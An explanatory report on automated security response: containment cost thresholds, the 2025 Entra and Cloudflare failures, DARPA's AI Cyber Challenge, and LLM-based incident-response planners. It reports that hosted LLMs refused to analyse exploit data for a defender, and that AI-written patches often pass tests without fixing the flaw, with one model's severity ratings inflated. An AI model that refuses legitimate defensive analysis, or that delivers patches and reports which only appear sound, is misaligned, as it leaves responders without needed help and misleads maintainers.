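MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, tests security products against staged attacks. Microsoft reported 100% protection in the 2023 round and named attack disruption among the capabilities it had entered. A staged attack can show that a product stops an intruder, but testing for wrongful lockouts requires observing weeks of ordinary work by people who travel, change jobs and forget passwords. Microsoft objected that the protection test in the 2024 round was unrealistic. It also objects to such tests more generally, saying that its products identify more than 100 million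 new threats in an average month, far more than a tester could collect.

### The case for acting without approval

Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2026* warns that AI has cut the time attackers need for some steps after a break-in from days to minutes (reported in Coker, 2026, *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*). These steps include finding credentials, moving between machines and copying data out. That speed leaves little time for anyone to approve containment.

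Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described one such intrusion in 2026. AI agents helped an attacker breach a company's network in under 10 hours, work that would once have taken weeks (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours*).

Ten hours is much shorter than weeks, but it is still enough time for someone to approve a containment step if anyone is awake. The agents that broke into Hugging Face took about six and a half hours to get from their first command to administrator rights, on a Saturday. The case for automatic action is therefore strongest at night, at weekends and in small teams. During office hours, a product could request approval first and act automatically only if nobody answered within a few minutes.

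Most attackers are also slower than those in these examples. Microsoft (2026) notes, in a digest of the same report, that AI-run attacks are still few and that people meaningfully direct most complex intrusions. One ransomware group it describes took as little as 24 hours from breaking in to encrypting files. But a team cannot tell from the first alert how fast an attacker will move.

### A threshold for containment

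The cost rule for escalating alerts also works for containment. Let *p* be the probability that an attack is real, *C* the cost of a wrong action and *L* the loss that acting now prevents. Acting is cheaper on average when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

which rearranges to

*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*)

A wrong containment can stop other people from working, which is more serious than a wrong escalation taking some of an analyst's time. The amounts below are invented.

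| Action | *C* | *L* | Act when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop | $500 | $50,000 | about 1% |
| Disconnect a hospital server | $2 million | $3 million | 40% |

The laptop's threshold looks worryingly low. In the earlier example, a company's detector raises about 1,000 false alerts and 10 true ones a day. Isolating a laptop after every alert would cost about $500,000 a day and prevent about the same amount in losses. The company would break even, but about 1,000 people a day would lose their connection unnecessarily.

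*L* is the added cost of waiting for a person to get to the alert, not the full cost of a breach. If an analyst on duty would isolate the same laptop five minutes later, the delay might cost only $500, and the threshold would rise from 1% to 50%. A company can therefore set a higher threshold during the day than at night.

*L* should also be net of the disruption the action causes when the attack is real. Disconnecting the hospital's server disrupts care whether or not an intruder is on it. If the $3 million does not already account for that $2 million disruption, the net gain is $1 million, and the threshold becomes 2 ÷ (2 + 1), or 67%.

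If Microsoft's 99% precision held for the hospital server, the software should disconnect it under either calculation. But 99% is an average over all of Defender's actions, and the rule requires the probability for this server on this evening. Hospital systems behave differently from the office computers that probably make up most of the data. Microsoft currently offers automatic isolation only for workstations. For critical machines, it uses narrower blocks intended to stop an attack from spreading without halting work.

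### Whose costs count

An employer might put the cost of wrongly isolating a laptop at $500, the pay for a few idle hours. If the user is a contractor who loses a $2,000 job that afternoon, the full cost is $2,500, and the threshold rises from 1% to about 5%. The employer has no financial reason to count the contractor's loss.

Leaving people out can also make the threshold too high. Suppose disconnecting a server full of customer records would cost a shop $100,000 in sales, and a theft would also cost it $100,000. Its threshold is 50%. If the theft would cost the customers a further $300,000 through fraud and lost time, *L* is $400,000 and the threshold falls to 20%. A shop that counts only its own money would leave the server connected at a probability of 30%, against its customers' interests.

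A wrong disconnection at the hospital delays patients' treatment, and so does ransomware. The hospital could estimate both harms, but it would have to weigh them against each other before an incident, when there is time to argue about it.

Microsoft's own incentives may partly explain a standard as strict as 99%. When Defender locks out a finance department by mistake, customers know at once and blame Microsoft. They are less likely to blame Microsoft for an attack that Defender detected with 60% confidence and left to an analyst. A single standard for every customer is also simpler to maintain than thousands of separate estimates of *C* and *L*.

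### Reversible actions first

A reversible action costs little because someone can end it. If isolating a laptop costs $100 of its user's work per hour, a mistaken isolation that an analyst lifts after two hours costs $200. A time limit caps the cost even if the analyst forgets to lift it. Wiping the laptop is irreversible and can destroy files that exist nowhere else, along with the evidence that would show whether the alert was correct.

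Suppose a wrong wipe costs $5,000. With $50,000 at stake, the rule would allow a wipe once *p* reaches about 9%. Once the software has isolated the laptop, though, the attacker can do little more with it, and waiting another day before wiping it might cost only $500. The threshold for wiping rises to 5,000 ÷ 5,500, or about 91%. Isolation gives the team time to investigate, which should move *p* close to zero or one before anyone takes a permanent action. Software that plans a sequence of actions has to account for how isolation changes the case for wiping.

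All five of Defender's actions in the table above are reversible in this sense, but analysts can reverse only the action, not all of its consequences. Surgeons may already have postponed an operation even if analysts reconnect a server within minutes. Reversal also requires someone on duty with the right permissions. Automatic action is most attractive at night, when a person locked out at the start of a shift may have to wait until morning.

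### The Entra lockouts of April 2025

The rule treats each action separately, but one fault can trigger the same action against thousands of people at once. A company can work around one locked account far more easily than a third of its accounts, so the harm grows faster than the number of accounts. Such a fault occurred in Entra ID, Microsoft's sign-in service for organisations, and something similar happened at Cloudflare seven months later. Neither case involved attack disruption or a model misjudging an attack. Nobody could have predicted these failures from a detector's precision, however high.

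On Friday 18 April 2025, Microsoft found that its internal logs had been storing some refresh tokens, which keep people signed in without re-entering their password. Microsoft normally logs only information about these tokens, not the tokens themselves. The company corrected the logging and cancelled the tokens as a precaution, but the cancellation mistakenly generated alerts that the users' credentials might have leaked. Many organisations have rules that block any account with such an alert, so their affected users were locked out.

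Office 365 IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) describes one of these lockouts first-hand. The writer could not sign in to Teams on Saturday morning and found in the audit log that a component called MACE Credential Revocation had cancelled the account's tokens at 05:01 UTC. Microsoft had added the component to the organisation's systems less than a minute earlier. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* reports that other administrators also saw the component appear just before the alerts.

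Nobody appears to have published a total for the lockouts, but forum posts give some idea of the scale. One firm that manages other companies' systems found about a third of its accounts locked within an hour, and another administrator received more than 20,000 alerts overnight, according to TechNadu's *Microsoft Entra Lockouts Spark Concern Over New Security Feature Rollout*.

Microsoft's support staff told customers that the alerts went out from 04:00 to 09:00 UTC on Sunday 20 April. The first-hand account puts them at the same time of day on Saturday, so Microsoft may have given the wrong date. Each user stayed locked out until someone restored the account. The writer of the first-hand account did this by resetting the password, which Entra treats as resolving the risk. The service health page showed no problem, and administrators had to work out for themselves whether thousands of passwords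 had really leaked.

A staged release would have limited the damage, because if Microsoft had first cancelled the tokens of a few hundred users and watched for an hour, it would have seen the false alerts before they reached everyone else. Restoring an earlier state was harder, because administrators could not safely clear the alerts without knowing which were false.

Customers could also have reduced the harm. They could have used a rule that asks a flagged user for a new password and a second proof of identity, which takes a legitimate user a few minutes, whereas a block can keep them from working for a morning. They could also have limited how many accounts a rule may block within an hour and had it page an administrator once it reached that limit. Such a limit would also help an attacker who compromises many accounts at once, so the page has to reach someone who responds immediately.

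### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's network carries traffic for many websites and protects them from attacks. One of its products uses a machine learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot, and websites can block requests that score as likely bots. The model needs a file listing its features, the traits of a request that it uses to make a prediction. Cloudflare rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network, because attackers change their methods quickly.

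Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account on the day of the outage. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database. The query that built the feature file then returned duplicate entries, and the file grew from about 60 features to more than 200. The traffic software had reserved memory for at most 200 features, and it crashed instead of rejecting the larger file. Visitors to customers' websites saw error pages.

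Some customers still used an older version of the software, which failed differently. It kept running but gave every request a score of zero, the score of an obvious bot. Websites that blocked bots by score therefore turned away many real visitors, while those that did not use the scores were unaffected. The blocked visitors were false positives, although the model had not assessed them.

Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack. Only part of the database had the new permissions, so some of the five-minute rebuilds produced a good file and others a bad one, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' equipment, coincidentally went down at the same time. The team spent the first hour and a half on a service that the fault had disrupted. From 13:37, it focused on restoring an older feature file. It stopped the production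 of new files at 14:24 and had a good one in place everywhere by 14:30.

The main outage lasted about three hours and ten minutes by Cloudflare's timeline, although InfoQ (2026) gives two hours and ten minutes. Some services did not recover fully until 17:06. ThousandEyes (2025), a network monitoring company, saw the errors from outside starting at about 11:30 and also traced them to the bot-detection component.

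Many customers could not sign in to Cloudflare's control panel during the outage because the login page depended on another service that had failed. Some could not have switched off the bot rules that were blocking their visitors. A way to reverse automatic blocking is of little use if the same fault disables it. Cloudflare has since built backup ways for its own staff to reach 18 key services, and more than 200 employees practised using them in April 2026.

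A second outage on 5 December 2025 affected about 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for 25 minutes, according to InfoQ. It also began with a configuration change that reached the whole network almost at once. Cloudflare was already releasing software in stages, watching for errors and automatically reversing bad changes. It has now extended this method to configuration, including files like the one that caused the November outage. Staged updates take longer to reach the whole network, which gives new bots slightly more time, but the company evidently considers this a minor drawback.

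If a new file is unreadable, Cloudflare's software now keeps using the last good version, which the company calls failing stale. A bot model with features from an hour ago is almost as good as a current one. Engineers have decided in advance whether each product should fail open (traffic passes without the check) or fail closed (traffic stops) when no good version is available.

The containment rule helps with that choice. Blocking all of a website's visitors does far more harm than admitting some bots for a few hours, so bot detection now fails open. For Cloudflare Access, which checks who may enter a company's internal applications, admitting the wrong people is worse than blocking everyone. During the outage it rejected nearly all new sign-ins, and none of the employees it rejected reached an application. Those employees lost hours of work, but if Access had failed open, anyone on the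 internet could have entered the applications.

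## Automated patching in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

Containment does not close the intruder's way in. Suppose the intruder in the clerk's case had entered the file server through a software flaw instead of with a password. If the team cleaned and reconnected the server without fixing the flaw, the intruder could return that afternoon. Eradication therefore includes fixing the flaw, usually by installing a patch (a change to the software).

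A patch does not undo what an intruder has already done. It does not restore altered customer records or disable stolen passwords and extra administrator accounts, which is why Hugging Face also replaced credentials and rebuilt servers.

Writing a patch can also be slow. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Google's Project Zero that vendors took 52 days on average to fix flaws in 2021.

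### The task and the scoring

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to develop systems that find and patch flaws without human help. Seven of the 42 teams that entered reached the final, and DARPA announced the results in August 2025. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the final using the competition's database and the teams' code. Several of these researchers work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team.

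The organisers planted 63 flaws, 40 in C code and 23 in Java, in real open-source projects such as curl and Wireshark. They wrote most of the flaws themselves so that an LLM could not recall a published fix. Some tasks covered a whole project and others only a recent change. The systems ran for about 143 hours, and each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on LLMs.

A working patch earned 3 to 6 points, and an input that proved a flaw existed earned 1 or 2. Correctly judging whether another tool's warning was real earned at most 1 point. Teams could gain up to 7 points for correctly grouping the submissions about one flaw, or lose up to 7 for grouping them wrongly. Points for most submissions fell by up to half as the deadline approached.

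The organisers also reduced a team's score on each task if many of its submissions were wrong. The published reductions fit the formula

multiplier = 1 − (1 − accuracy)⁴

A system with 90% accuracy lost almost none of its score, and one with 50% accuracy lost only about 6%. This encouraged teams to submit patches they were unsure of. People who maintain open-source projects would probably be less tolerant if half the patches they received were wrong.

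### How the winning system worked

Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, ran fuzzers in parallel to look for flaws. Fuzzers are programs that feed software huge numbers of altered inputs until it crashes. LLMs wrote scripts to generate better starting inputs for the fuzzers, and other LLM agents read the code and listed places that looked vulnerable.

To reproduce a suspected flaw, Atlantis used one agent to find an input that would reach the vulnerable code, and another that tried to make that input trigger the flaw. It passed failed attempts to the fuzzers, which could sometimes turn an input that almost worked into one that did.

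Eight patching agents of different designs then tried to write a fix, and Atlantis stopped when any of them produced a valid one. To check a patch, Atlantis compiled the patched program, reran the triggering input and ran the project's own tests. An LLM judged whether the patch addressed the cause of the flaw. Before submitting the patch, Atlantis tested it against other inputs that triggered the same flaw.

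Atlantis scored 392.8 points, nearly 80% more than Trail of Bits' second-placed system. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gaps between teams to reliability. The second- and third-placed systems scored well early but largely stopped partway through, possibly because one project needed about a terabyte of disk space.

### The results

The seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA first gave the total as 70 and later corrected it to 63. The article also says the teams patched 68% of the flaws they identified, but 43 is 68% of all 63 planted flaws and 80% of the 54 they found.

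The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and the teams supplied patches for 11. All 11 were in Java projects, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. Zhang and colleagues count 25 real flaws and 12 patches.

Teams submitted patches in 45 minutes on average. They spent about $152 per task, but the DARPA slides count any successful submission as a task, including a proof that a flaw exists or an assessment of a warning. The teams spent about $359,000 in total, or roughly $8,300 for each planted flaw they patched. The $8,300 includes the cost of finding the flaws and of several systems solving the same one, so a single system might find and patch a flaw for less. It excludes the salaries of the people who built the systems.

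### A patch that passes the tests and is still wrong

Shen and colleagues describe a flaw in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. In mruby, a compiler translates Ruby code and a second component runs the result. When a function receives 15 or more values, the compiler should pack them into a single list, but in one situation it failed to do so for exactly 15 values. The second component then treated an ordinary value as the memory address of a list and read memory it should not have read.

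The developers corrected the compiler. An AI agent instead added a check at the point of the crash that the value was a list. The original input no longer crashed the program, and the patch passed. But a similar call to another function still caused the same illegal read. If the first value was a list, the program silently used its contents in place of the real values and gave a wrong answer.

Crash reports make misplaced patches more likely because they show where a program failed, which may be far from the error that caused the failure. For 92 flaws whose proper fix lay outside the functions named in the crash report, 64% of the patches by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol changed one of those functions and still passed the test.

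Other patches stop the attack but also block legitimate use. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes a plausible patch for the programming language PHP that stopped a crash by rejecting mixtures of numbers and text that PHP is supposed to accept.

### How often patches are wrong

Several studies more closely examined patches that had passed basic checks. Zhang and colleagues had experts review patches for the competition's flaws. *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* (2025) covers Linux kernel patches that its researchers checked by hand, and *Why LLMs Fail* (2026) covers patches for Java programs. Le and colleagues ran the tests that each project's developers had written for their own fix. Shen and colleagues tried related malicious inputs and compared the program's behaviour on ordinary ones.

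| Study | Patches | Check they had passed | Share still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* | 31 by GPT-4o | Stopped the crash | 45% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 53 by Claude Code | Compiled, stopped the crash, passed the project's tests | 38% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Atlantis's patches in the final | Atlantis's own checks | 16% |
| *Why LLMs Fail* | About 112 | Passed functional tests | 29% still exploitable |
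| Le and colleagues | 101 by Claude Opus 4.7 | Stopped the crash | 33% failed the developers' test |
| Shen and colleagues | The best three of 11 agents, on 213 tasks | Stopped the crash | About half |

The rates are not directly comparable, because Shen and colleagues deliberately chose flaws whose fix lies away from the crash, and a developers' test can reject a sound patch that handles an unusual input differently. Newer models do better on Le and colleagues' measure, but nearly all of the improvement came with Claude Opus 4.7. The failure rate was 44% for Claude Sonnet 4.0 and 43% for Sonnet 4.5.

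Checking patches more thoroughly before submission helps. Shellphish, another finalist, fuzzed each patched program for five minutes, and all its patches in the final were correct. It also filtered its patches strictly and may have had easier flaws to fix, so the extra fuzzing probably explains only part of its accuracy.

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports much worse results for six recent flaws that needed changes in several places. Of 6,080 patches, 26% fixed the flaw cleanly, 20% fixed it but changed the program's behaviour, and 54% left it open, added a new flaw or both. When the models were given only accurate information about the flaw, the clean-fix rate rose to 31%.

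Trail of Bits criticised the study because some prompts told the models to apply the wrong fix or forbade testing. It calculated that 86% of patches blocked the supplied exploit. In the Open Source Security Foundation guide *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, Wheeler accepts that the study covered only complex flaws but notes that blocking one exploit is not a full repair. Neither side is neutral, since Trail of Bits works with OpenAI on AI patching and the 1Password paper by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, criticises two patches from that project.

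### AI patching in late 2026

The competition's rules required finalists to publish their systems' code, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's report. By March 2026 the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Theori, which came third, now sells its system, while Trail of Bits mostly works on open-source software.

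AI companies run much larger programmes. In June 2026, Trail of Bits and OpenAI started a scheme to repair open-source software. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) counts 64 proposed code changes and 51 reported issues across 19 projects in the first week, but does not give the number that maintainers accepted.

Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of flaws that its Claude models have found. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, and maintainers had fixed 629 of them, or 12%. The count includes all fixes, regardless of who wrote them, so it does not show how many AI-written patches maintainers accepted. None of these programmes appears to have published that number, which would be the best measure of whether the patches are useful.

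By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had fixed 97, according to a copy of the dashboard's text posted on the Openwall (2026) mailing list. Reports without a fix rose from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500 in less than six months. Some of the unfixed reports are recent, and maintainers may have decided that others were not worth fixing.

Even the count of fixes is uncertain. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026), who works for the security company VulnCheck, found that an earlier version of the dashboard showed 421 fixed flaws, while Anthropic's detailed ledger listed 202. Garrity also found that Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Inflated ratings can lead maintainers to address less dangerous flaws first.

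Most of the checking also falls on maintainers. Outside security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed for Anthropic, but 63% of the reports went to maintainers without that review, sometimes at the maintainers' request. An attached patch may not save maintainers much time. Mierczuk and colleagues argue that someone who understands a complex flaw well enough to check a patch could often have written one.

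A Linux Foundation survey covered in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) found that large projects suffer most from low-quality AI submissions and that their maintainers rank burnout as their top concern. GitHub and Microsoft have tried to filter findings before sending them to maintainers. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects.

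### Patching during a breach

The finalists' systems started with the source code and a working way to build and test each program. A company under attack may have neither, especially for a commercial product, and then it has to wait for the vendor's patch. It may not know which flaw the attacker used, but its logs may contain the exploit, which would save a patching system from having to reproduce the flaw. Hosted LLMs might refuse to analyse that exploit, as they did for Hugging Face.

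When a flaw is found before an attack, there is time to review the patch. During a breach, each hour of testing gives the attacker another hour of access, so installing a less thoroughly tested patch can make sense. But blocking the route to the server or switching off the vulnerable feature is often better, because responders can undo either within minutes, whereas a bad patch might corrupt data for days before anyone notices.

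If the service has to stay up, a patch that only blocks the known exploit is still useful as containment. But an attacker can try other inputs, so the team should not treat the patch as eradication and would have to replace it with a proper repair once the immediate danger had passed. Even the best three agents in Shen and colleagues' test failed against related inputs in 18% to 25% of tasks.

The competition's 45-minute average also covers only the time until a system submits its patch. An organisation still has to test the patch with its own software and install it on every affected machine. Cybersecurity Dive reports that operators of critical infrastructure often struggle to test patches on their customised equipment, if they can patch it at all. Installation may require a restart, which erases evidence held in memory unless responders copy it first.

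After installing the patch, the team has to search its logs for earlier use of the flaw, including by other attackers, and deal with the accounts, credentials and data an intruder could have reached. The order of these steps matters because an intruder who notices one may use whatever access remains.

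## An AI planner for eviction and recovery

Suppose the clerk's company has disconnected the file server and disabled the two accounts. Wiping the server now would remove the intruder's tools but also destroy records showing which other machines the intruder reached. Copying the disk first would preserve those records but keep the accounts department waiting longer. Responders usually make such choices from experience or by following a playbook.

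*Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2025) presents a planner in which an LLM chooses the next step. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (Gao, Hammar and Li, 2026) extends this approach with an agent that also revises its assessment of the attack as new alerts arrive. Both planners cover the whole response but best suit the work after containment, because planning each step takes minutes and an attack may spread faster than that.

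### Response as a decision problem

Gao and colleagues describe incident response as a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model of making a series of decisions without seeing the full situation.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the clerk's case |
|---|---|---|
| *s* | The hidden state of the recovery | The intruder may still have access to another machine |
| *o* | What the team can observe | Logs and alerts |
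| *a* | An action, written in words or as a command | Copy the server's disk |
| *θ* | The attacker's tactics | A stolen password and new administrator rights |
| *c*(*s*, *a*) | The time the action takes in that state | 40 minutes |

The state has six yes-or-no entries. They record whether the team has contained the attack, worked out its extent, preserved the evidence, evicted the attacker, hardened the system against the same attack and restored service. Recovery is complete when all six are "yes". The planner tries to minimise the expected total time until then:

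E[*c*(*s*₀, *a*₀) + *c*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + *c*(*s*₂, *a*₂) + …]

The cost rule for a single containment step compares one action with waiting. Here the state also includes what the team has already done.

Nobody can see the true state, so the planner needs a belief, which is a probability for each possible state given the logs so far. Gao, Li and Hammar (2026), in *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning*, estimate this belief by asking the LLM for the state many times and counting its answers. In one test, an attacker had compromised four of five servers. The estimated chance of being safe was 4% to 10% for each of those four and 92% for the untouched one.

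The model treats each server's condition as independent of the others, which keeps the calculation small. But intruders move from one machine to the next, so finding one compromised server should raise suspicion about its neighbours.

### From logs to a command

The February 2026 agent gives four functions to one LLM with 14 billion parameters, small enough for a team to run itself.

1. Perception: the LLM reads the logs and past actions and estimates the six entries.
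2. Reasoning: using a guess about the attacker's tactics, it predicts how an action would change the state and which alerts would follow.
3. Planning: it proposes three actions, simulates three complete recoveries from each, and takes the action with the shortest average recovery. This is called lookahead.
4. Action: it writes the chosen step as a concrete instruction with a reason.

After each step, the agent compares the alerts it predicted with the ones that arrived. If they differ a lot, it prompts GPT-5.2, a larger model hosted by OpenAI, to suggest different tactics, then plans again. This check is weakest when the alerts come from harmless activity. The agent's LLM had an F1 score of 0.57 for predicting alerts from normal activity, compared with 0.74 to 0.88 for the most common kinds of attack. A burst of false alarms could therefore cause the agent to reject a correct assessment of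 the attack.

Relying on GPT-5.2 also weakens one advantage of a small model, because its provider could refuse the request, as providers did when Hugging Face submitted attack data. Gao and colleagues suggest that their own LLM could eventually take over this step.

### Three candidate actions

With lookahead, the LLM would propose three first steps for the clerk's file server and simulate three recoveries from each. The times in this example are invented, and the totals include the first step.

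| First step | Simulated recoveries (minutes) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the server's disk | 200, 210, 220 | 210 |
| Repair a flaw in the mail system that the intruder never used | 220, 230, 240 | 230 |
| Wipe the server | 150, 300, 330 | 260 |

In the 150-minute recovery, the intruder had reached only the file server, so wiping it solved the problem. In the other two recoveries, the intruder had reached another machine, and the team had to find it without the evidence the team had just destroyed. Repairing the mail system changes none of the six entries, so it only adds 20 minutes to the recovery.

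The planner copies the disk, reads the new logs and repeats the process. If it had simulated only one recovery per action, it might have wiped the server because of the lucky 150-minute run.

The simulations come from the same LLM that proposed the actions. If the LLM wrongly assumed that the intruder had reached only the file server, all three simulated recoveries after a wipe would take about 150 minutes, and the planner would choose the wipe and destroy the evidence. Running more simulations would not correct that assumption.

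The simulations also leave out some kinds of harm. The prompt for predicting the next state allows an entry to change from "no" to "yes" but never back, so a simulation could never show that reconnecting an infected machine undoes the containment.

### What counts as a hallucinated action

People usually call an LLM's output a hallucination when it is plausible but false. Hammar and colleagues use a narrower definition based on progress. Let *J*(*s*) be the expected time left to recover from state *s*, and let *s*′ be the state after the action. The action is hallucinated if

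*J*(*s*) − E[*J*(*s*′)] = 0

so the team is no closer to recovery than before. Repairing the mail system in the example is hallucinated even though the instruction might be technically perfect.

Taken literally, the equals sign excludes actions that increase the expected remaining time. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) corrected this by counting any action that does not reduce that time, such as patching a vulnerability that does not exist or shutting down a component unrelated to the incident.

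Both definitions consider only recovery time. An action that speeds up recovery would not count as hallucinated even if it deleted the only copy of a customer's files or needlessly locked two hundred employees out for a day.

### The 2025 bound

A planner can end up with a hallucinated action because it picks a useless candidate when a useful one was available, or because all its candidates are useless. Hammar and colleagues analyse both cases.

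They prove that the planner never picks a useless action over a useful one if it runs enough simulations and

*δ* > 2*η* × *J*max × (*J̃*max + 1)

Here *δ* is the smallest saving in expected recovery time that any useful action provides. *J*max is the longest expected recovery from any state, and *J̃*max is the same figure according to the LLM. For each state and action, the LLM's prediction error is the sum of the differences between the predicted and true probabilities of every next state, and *η* is the largest such sum.

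This condition is very strict. Suppose the longest expected recovery is 10 actions, the LLM's estimate is also 10, and every useful action saves a full step, so *δ* = 1. Then *η* must be below 1/220, or about 0.0045. An LLM that gave the true next state a 98% probability every time would have an *η* of 0.04, almost nine times the limit. *η* must also stay below the limit for attacks unlike any in the training data.

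For the second case, let *h* be the probability that the LLM proposes a useless action. If *N* proposals are independent, they are all useless with probability *hᴺ*. Nobody knows *h*, so the researchers estimate it by checking *L* sample actions. If *h̄* is the share of useless actions in the sample, then

P(*h* ≥ *h̄* + *ε*) ≤ e^(−2*ε*²*L*)

The paper uses 30 samples and 99% confidence, which makes *ε* about 0.28. If 3 of the 30 actions were useless, the team could be 99% confident that *h* was below about 0.38. With three candidates, the chance that all are useless would be at most 0.38³, or about 5%. With six, it would be about 0.3%.

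The independence assumption is doubtful, because an LLM that misreads a log will probably misread it again when asked for another proposal. If it proposes useless actions 10% of the time because it completely misunderstands one incident in ten, all three candidates will be useless in 10% of incidents, instead of the 0.1% that independence implies. The sample also has to resemble future incidents, but attackers change their methods.

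In the experiments, the measured hallucination rate stayed below the bound. As the planner considered more candidates, the rate fell roughly linearly, while the bound fell exponentially. Hammar and colleagues infer that their proof's conditions did not fully hold, because they ran only three simulations per action to save time. Repeated mistakes across candidates would also produce this pattern. Hammar and colleagues recommend that in most cases people validate the planner's actions before carrying them out.

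### When the planner should ask for help

The 2026 version can decline to act. It compares the predicted remaining times *T*₁, *T*₂ and *T*₃ for its three candidates and calculates a consistency score:

*λ* = exp(−0.9 × the average squared distance of the *T*s from their mean)

The score is 1 if the predictions are identical and approaches 0 as they spread out. In the experiments, the planner acted only if the score was above 0.9. Otherwise it asked for feedback, from a test on a copy of the system or from an expert, and proposed new actions.

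Hammar and colleagues illustrate the score with an attack on a database, where the LLM predicts 10, 12 and 11 remaining actions for three sensible steps. They describe these estimates as similar, but the score is only 0.55, so the planner in their experiments would have requested help. With whole-number predictions, it would act only if all three were identical.

A wide spread can also mean that one option is clearly better. If the predictions were 3, 8 and 8, the score would be less than 0.01, and the planner would not take the best action. This may explain why about half of its requests for feedback were unnecessary (1.13 of 2.24 on average).

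To set the threshold, the researchers collected 100 cases in which the planner would have chosen a hallucinated action, then chose a score that would let at most 5% of such cases through. This limits how often a hallucinated action passes the check if new incidents resemble those 100 cases. The share of approved actions that are hallucinated could be higher or lower than 5%.

Declining to act reduced the planner's hallucination rate from 6% to 2%. The feedback in these tests explained why an action worked or failed, which is better advice than a team facing an unfamiliar attack can expect.

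### Results on recorded incidents

Hammar and colleagues tested the 2025 planner on logs from 25 incidents in four public datasets, plus five false alarms. They compared it with three much larger general models that had no special training for the task. They wrote a correct response plan for each incident and counted the actions each model needed to recover, with unnecessary actions counting double.

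| Dataset | 2025 planner | Best larger model | Planner's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTU-Malware-2014 | 14.22 | 14.39 (DeepSeek-R1) | 1% shorter |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | 12.78 | 12.71 (OpenAI o3) | Less than 1% longer |
| AIT-IDS-V2-2022 | 14.41 | 15.53 (Gemini 2.5) | 7% shorter |
| CSLE-IDS-2024 | 12.41 | 16.71 (Gemini 2.5) | 26% shorter |
| Average | 13.46 | 16.21 (Gemini 2.5) | 17% shorter |

The paper's headline gain of up to 22% matches the comparison with o3, which had the longest average. Picking the best larger model for each dataset somewhat favors the larger models, since a team would not know in advance which one to use. But most of the planner's advantage comes from one dataset. That dataset came from Hammar's own testbed, and the attacks that the researchers used to create training examples include the exploits named in its description. The planner may have done well there partly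 because the incidents resembled its training examples.

The planner failed to recover the system in 3.0% of cases, compared with 3.3% for Gemini 2.5, so its main advantage was shorter plans. The average rose from 13.46 to 25.68 without its special training and to 20.87 without lookahead. Looking up current threat information made a smaller difference.

The researchers built 500 training examples from attacks on their testbed, then had Gemini 2.5 and o3 generate similar ones until they had 68,000. The February 2026 agent predicted all six entries correctly in 98% of test cases, but those cases came from the same collection, so the figure mostly measures how well the LLM learned to match synthetic answers.

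Hammar and colleagues reduced the average to 12.02 with the 2026 version, 26% below Gemini 2.5's average. Gao and colleagues report recovery up to 23% faster than with the same three larger models.

These percentages don't measure hours saved. In one example, the correct plan has six actions, including blocking a network address and upgrading every server from Windows XP. Blocking the address might take a minute and the upgrade several weeks, but each counts as one action. Gao and colleagues define their measure in minutes, but in their tests they counted one unit per action, one more for an unnecessary action and 20 for a failed recovery. GPT-5.2 judged whether each action worked, although the agent also uses GPT-5.2 to revise its guesses about the attack.

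### Running the plans on copied networks

Two papers from August 2026 each describe a harder test that runs the commands in a digital twin, a working copy of the affected network. The planner can try an action there before anyone applies it to the real network. An action that fails in the copy gets an infinite penalty, so the planner discards it.

In the first, with five servers, the new planner recovered the system in about 90% of runs. Gao and colleagues also tested the 2025 planner's method, which recovered it in 50% to 65% of runs, and larger general models, which stayed below 75%. When the researchers judged the 2025 planner's plans by reading them, it had failed in only 3% of cases. The incidents differed, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a plan can read well and still contain commands that do not work.

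Gao, Chen and Li (2026), in *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference*, tested a similar planner on a network of 33 components.

| Attack | Planner's recovery rate | Best general model | Planning time | Time to run the commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 90% | 72% | 80 minutes | 44 seconds |
| Experienced | 88% | 67% | 103 minutes | 138 seconds |
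| Expert | 86% | 60% | 107 minutes | 144 seconds |

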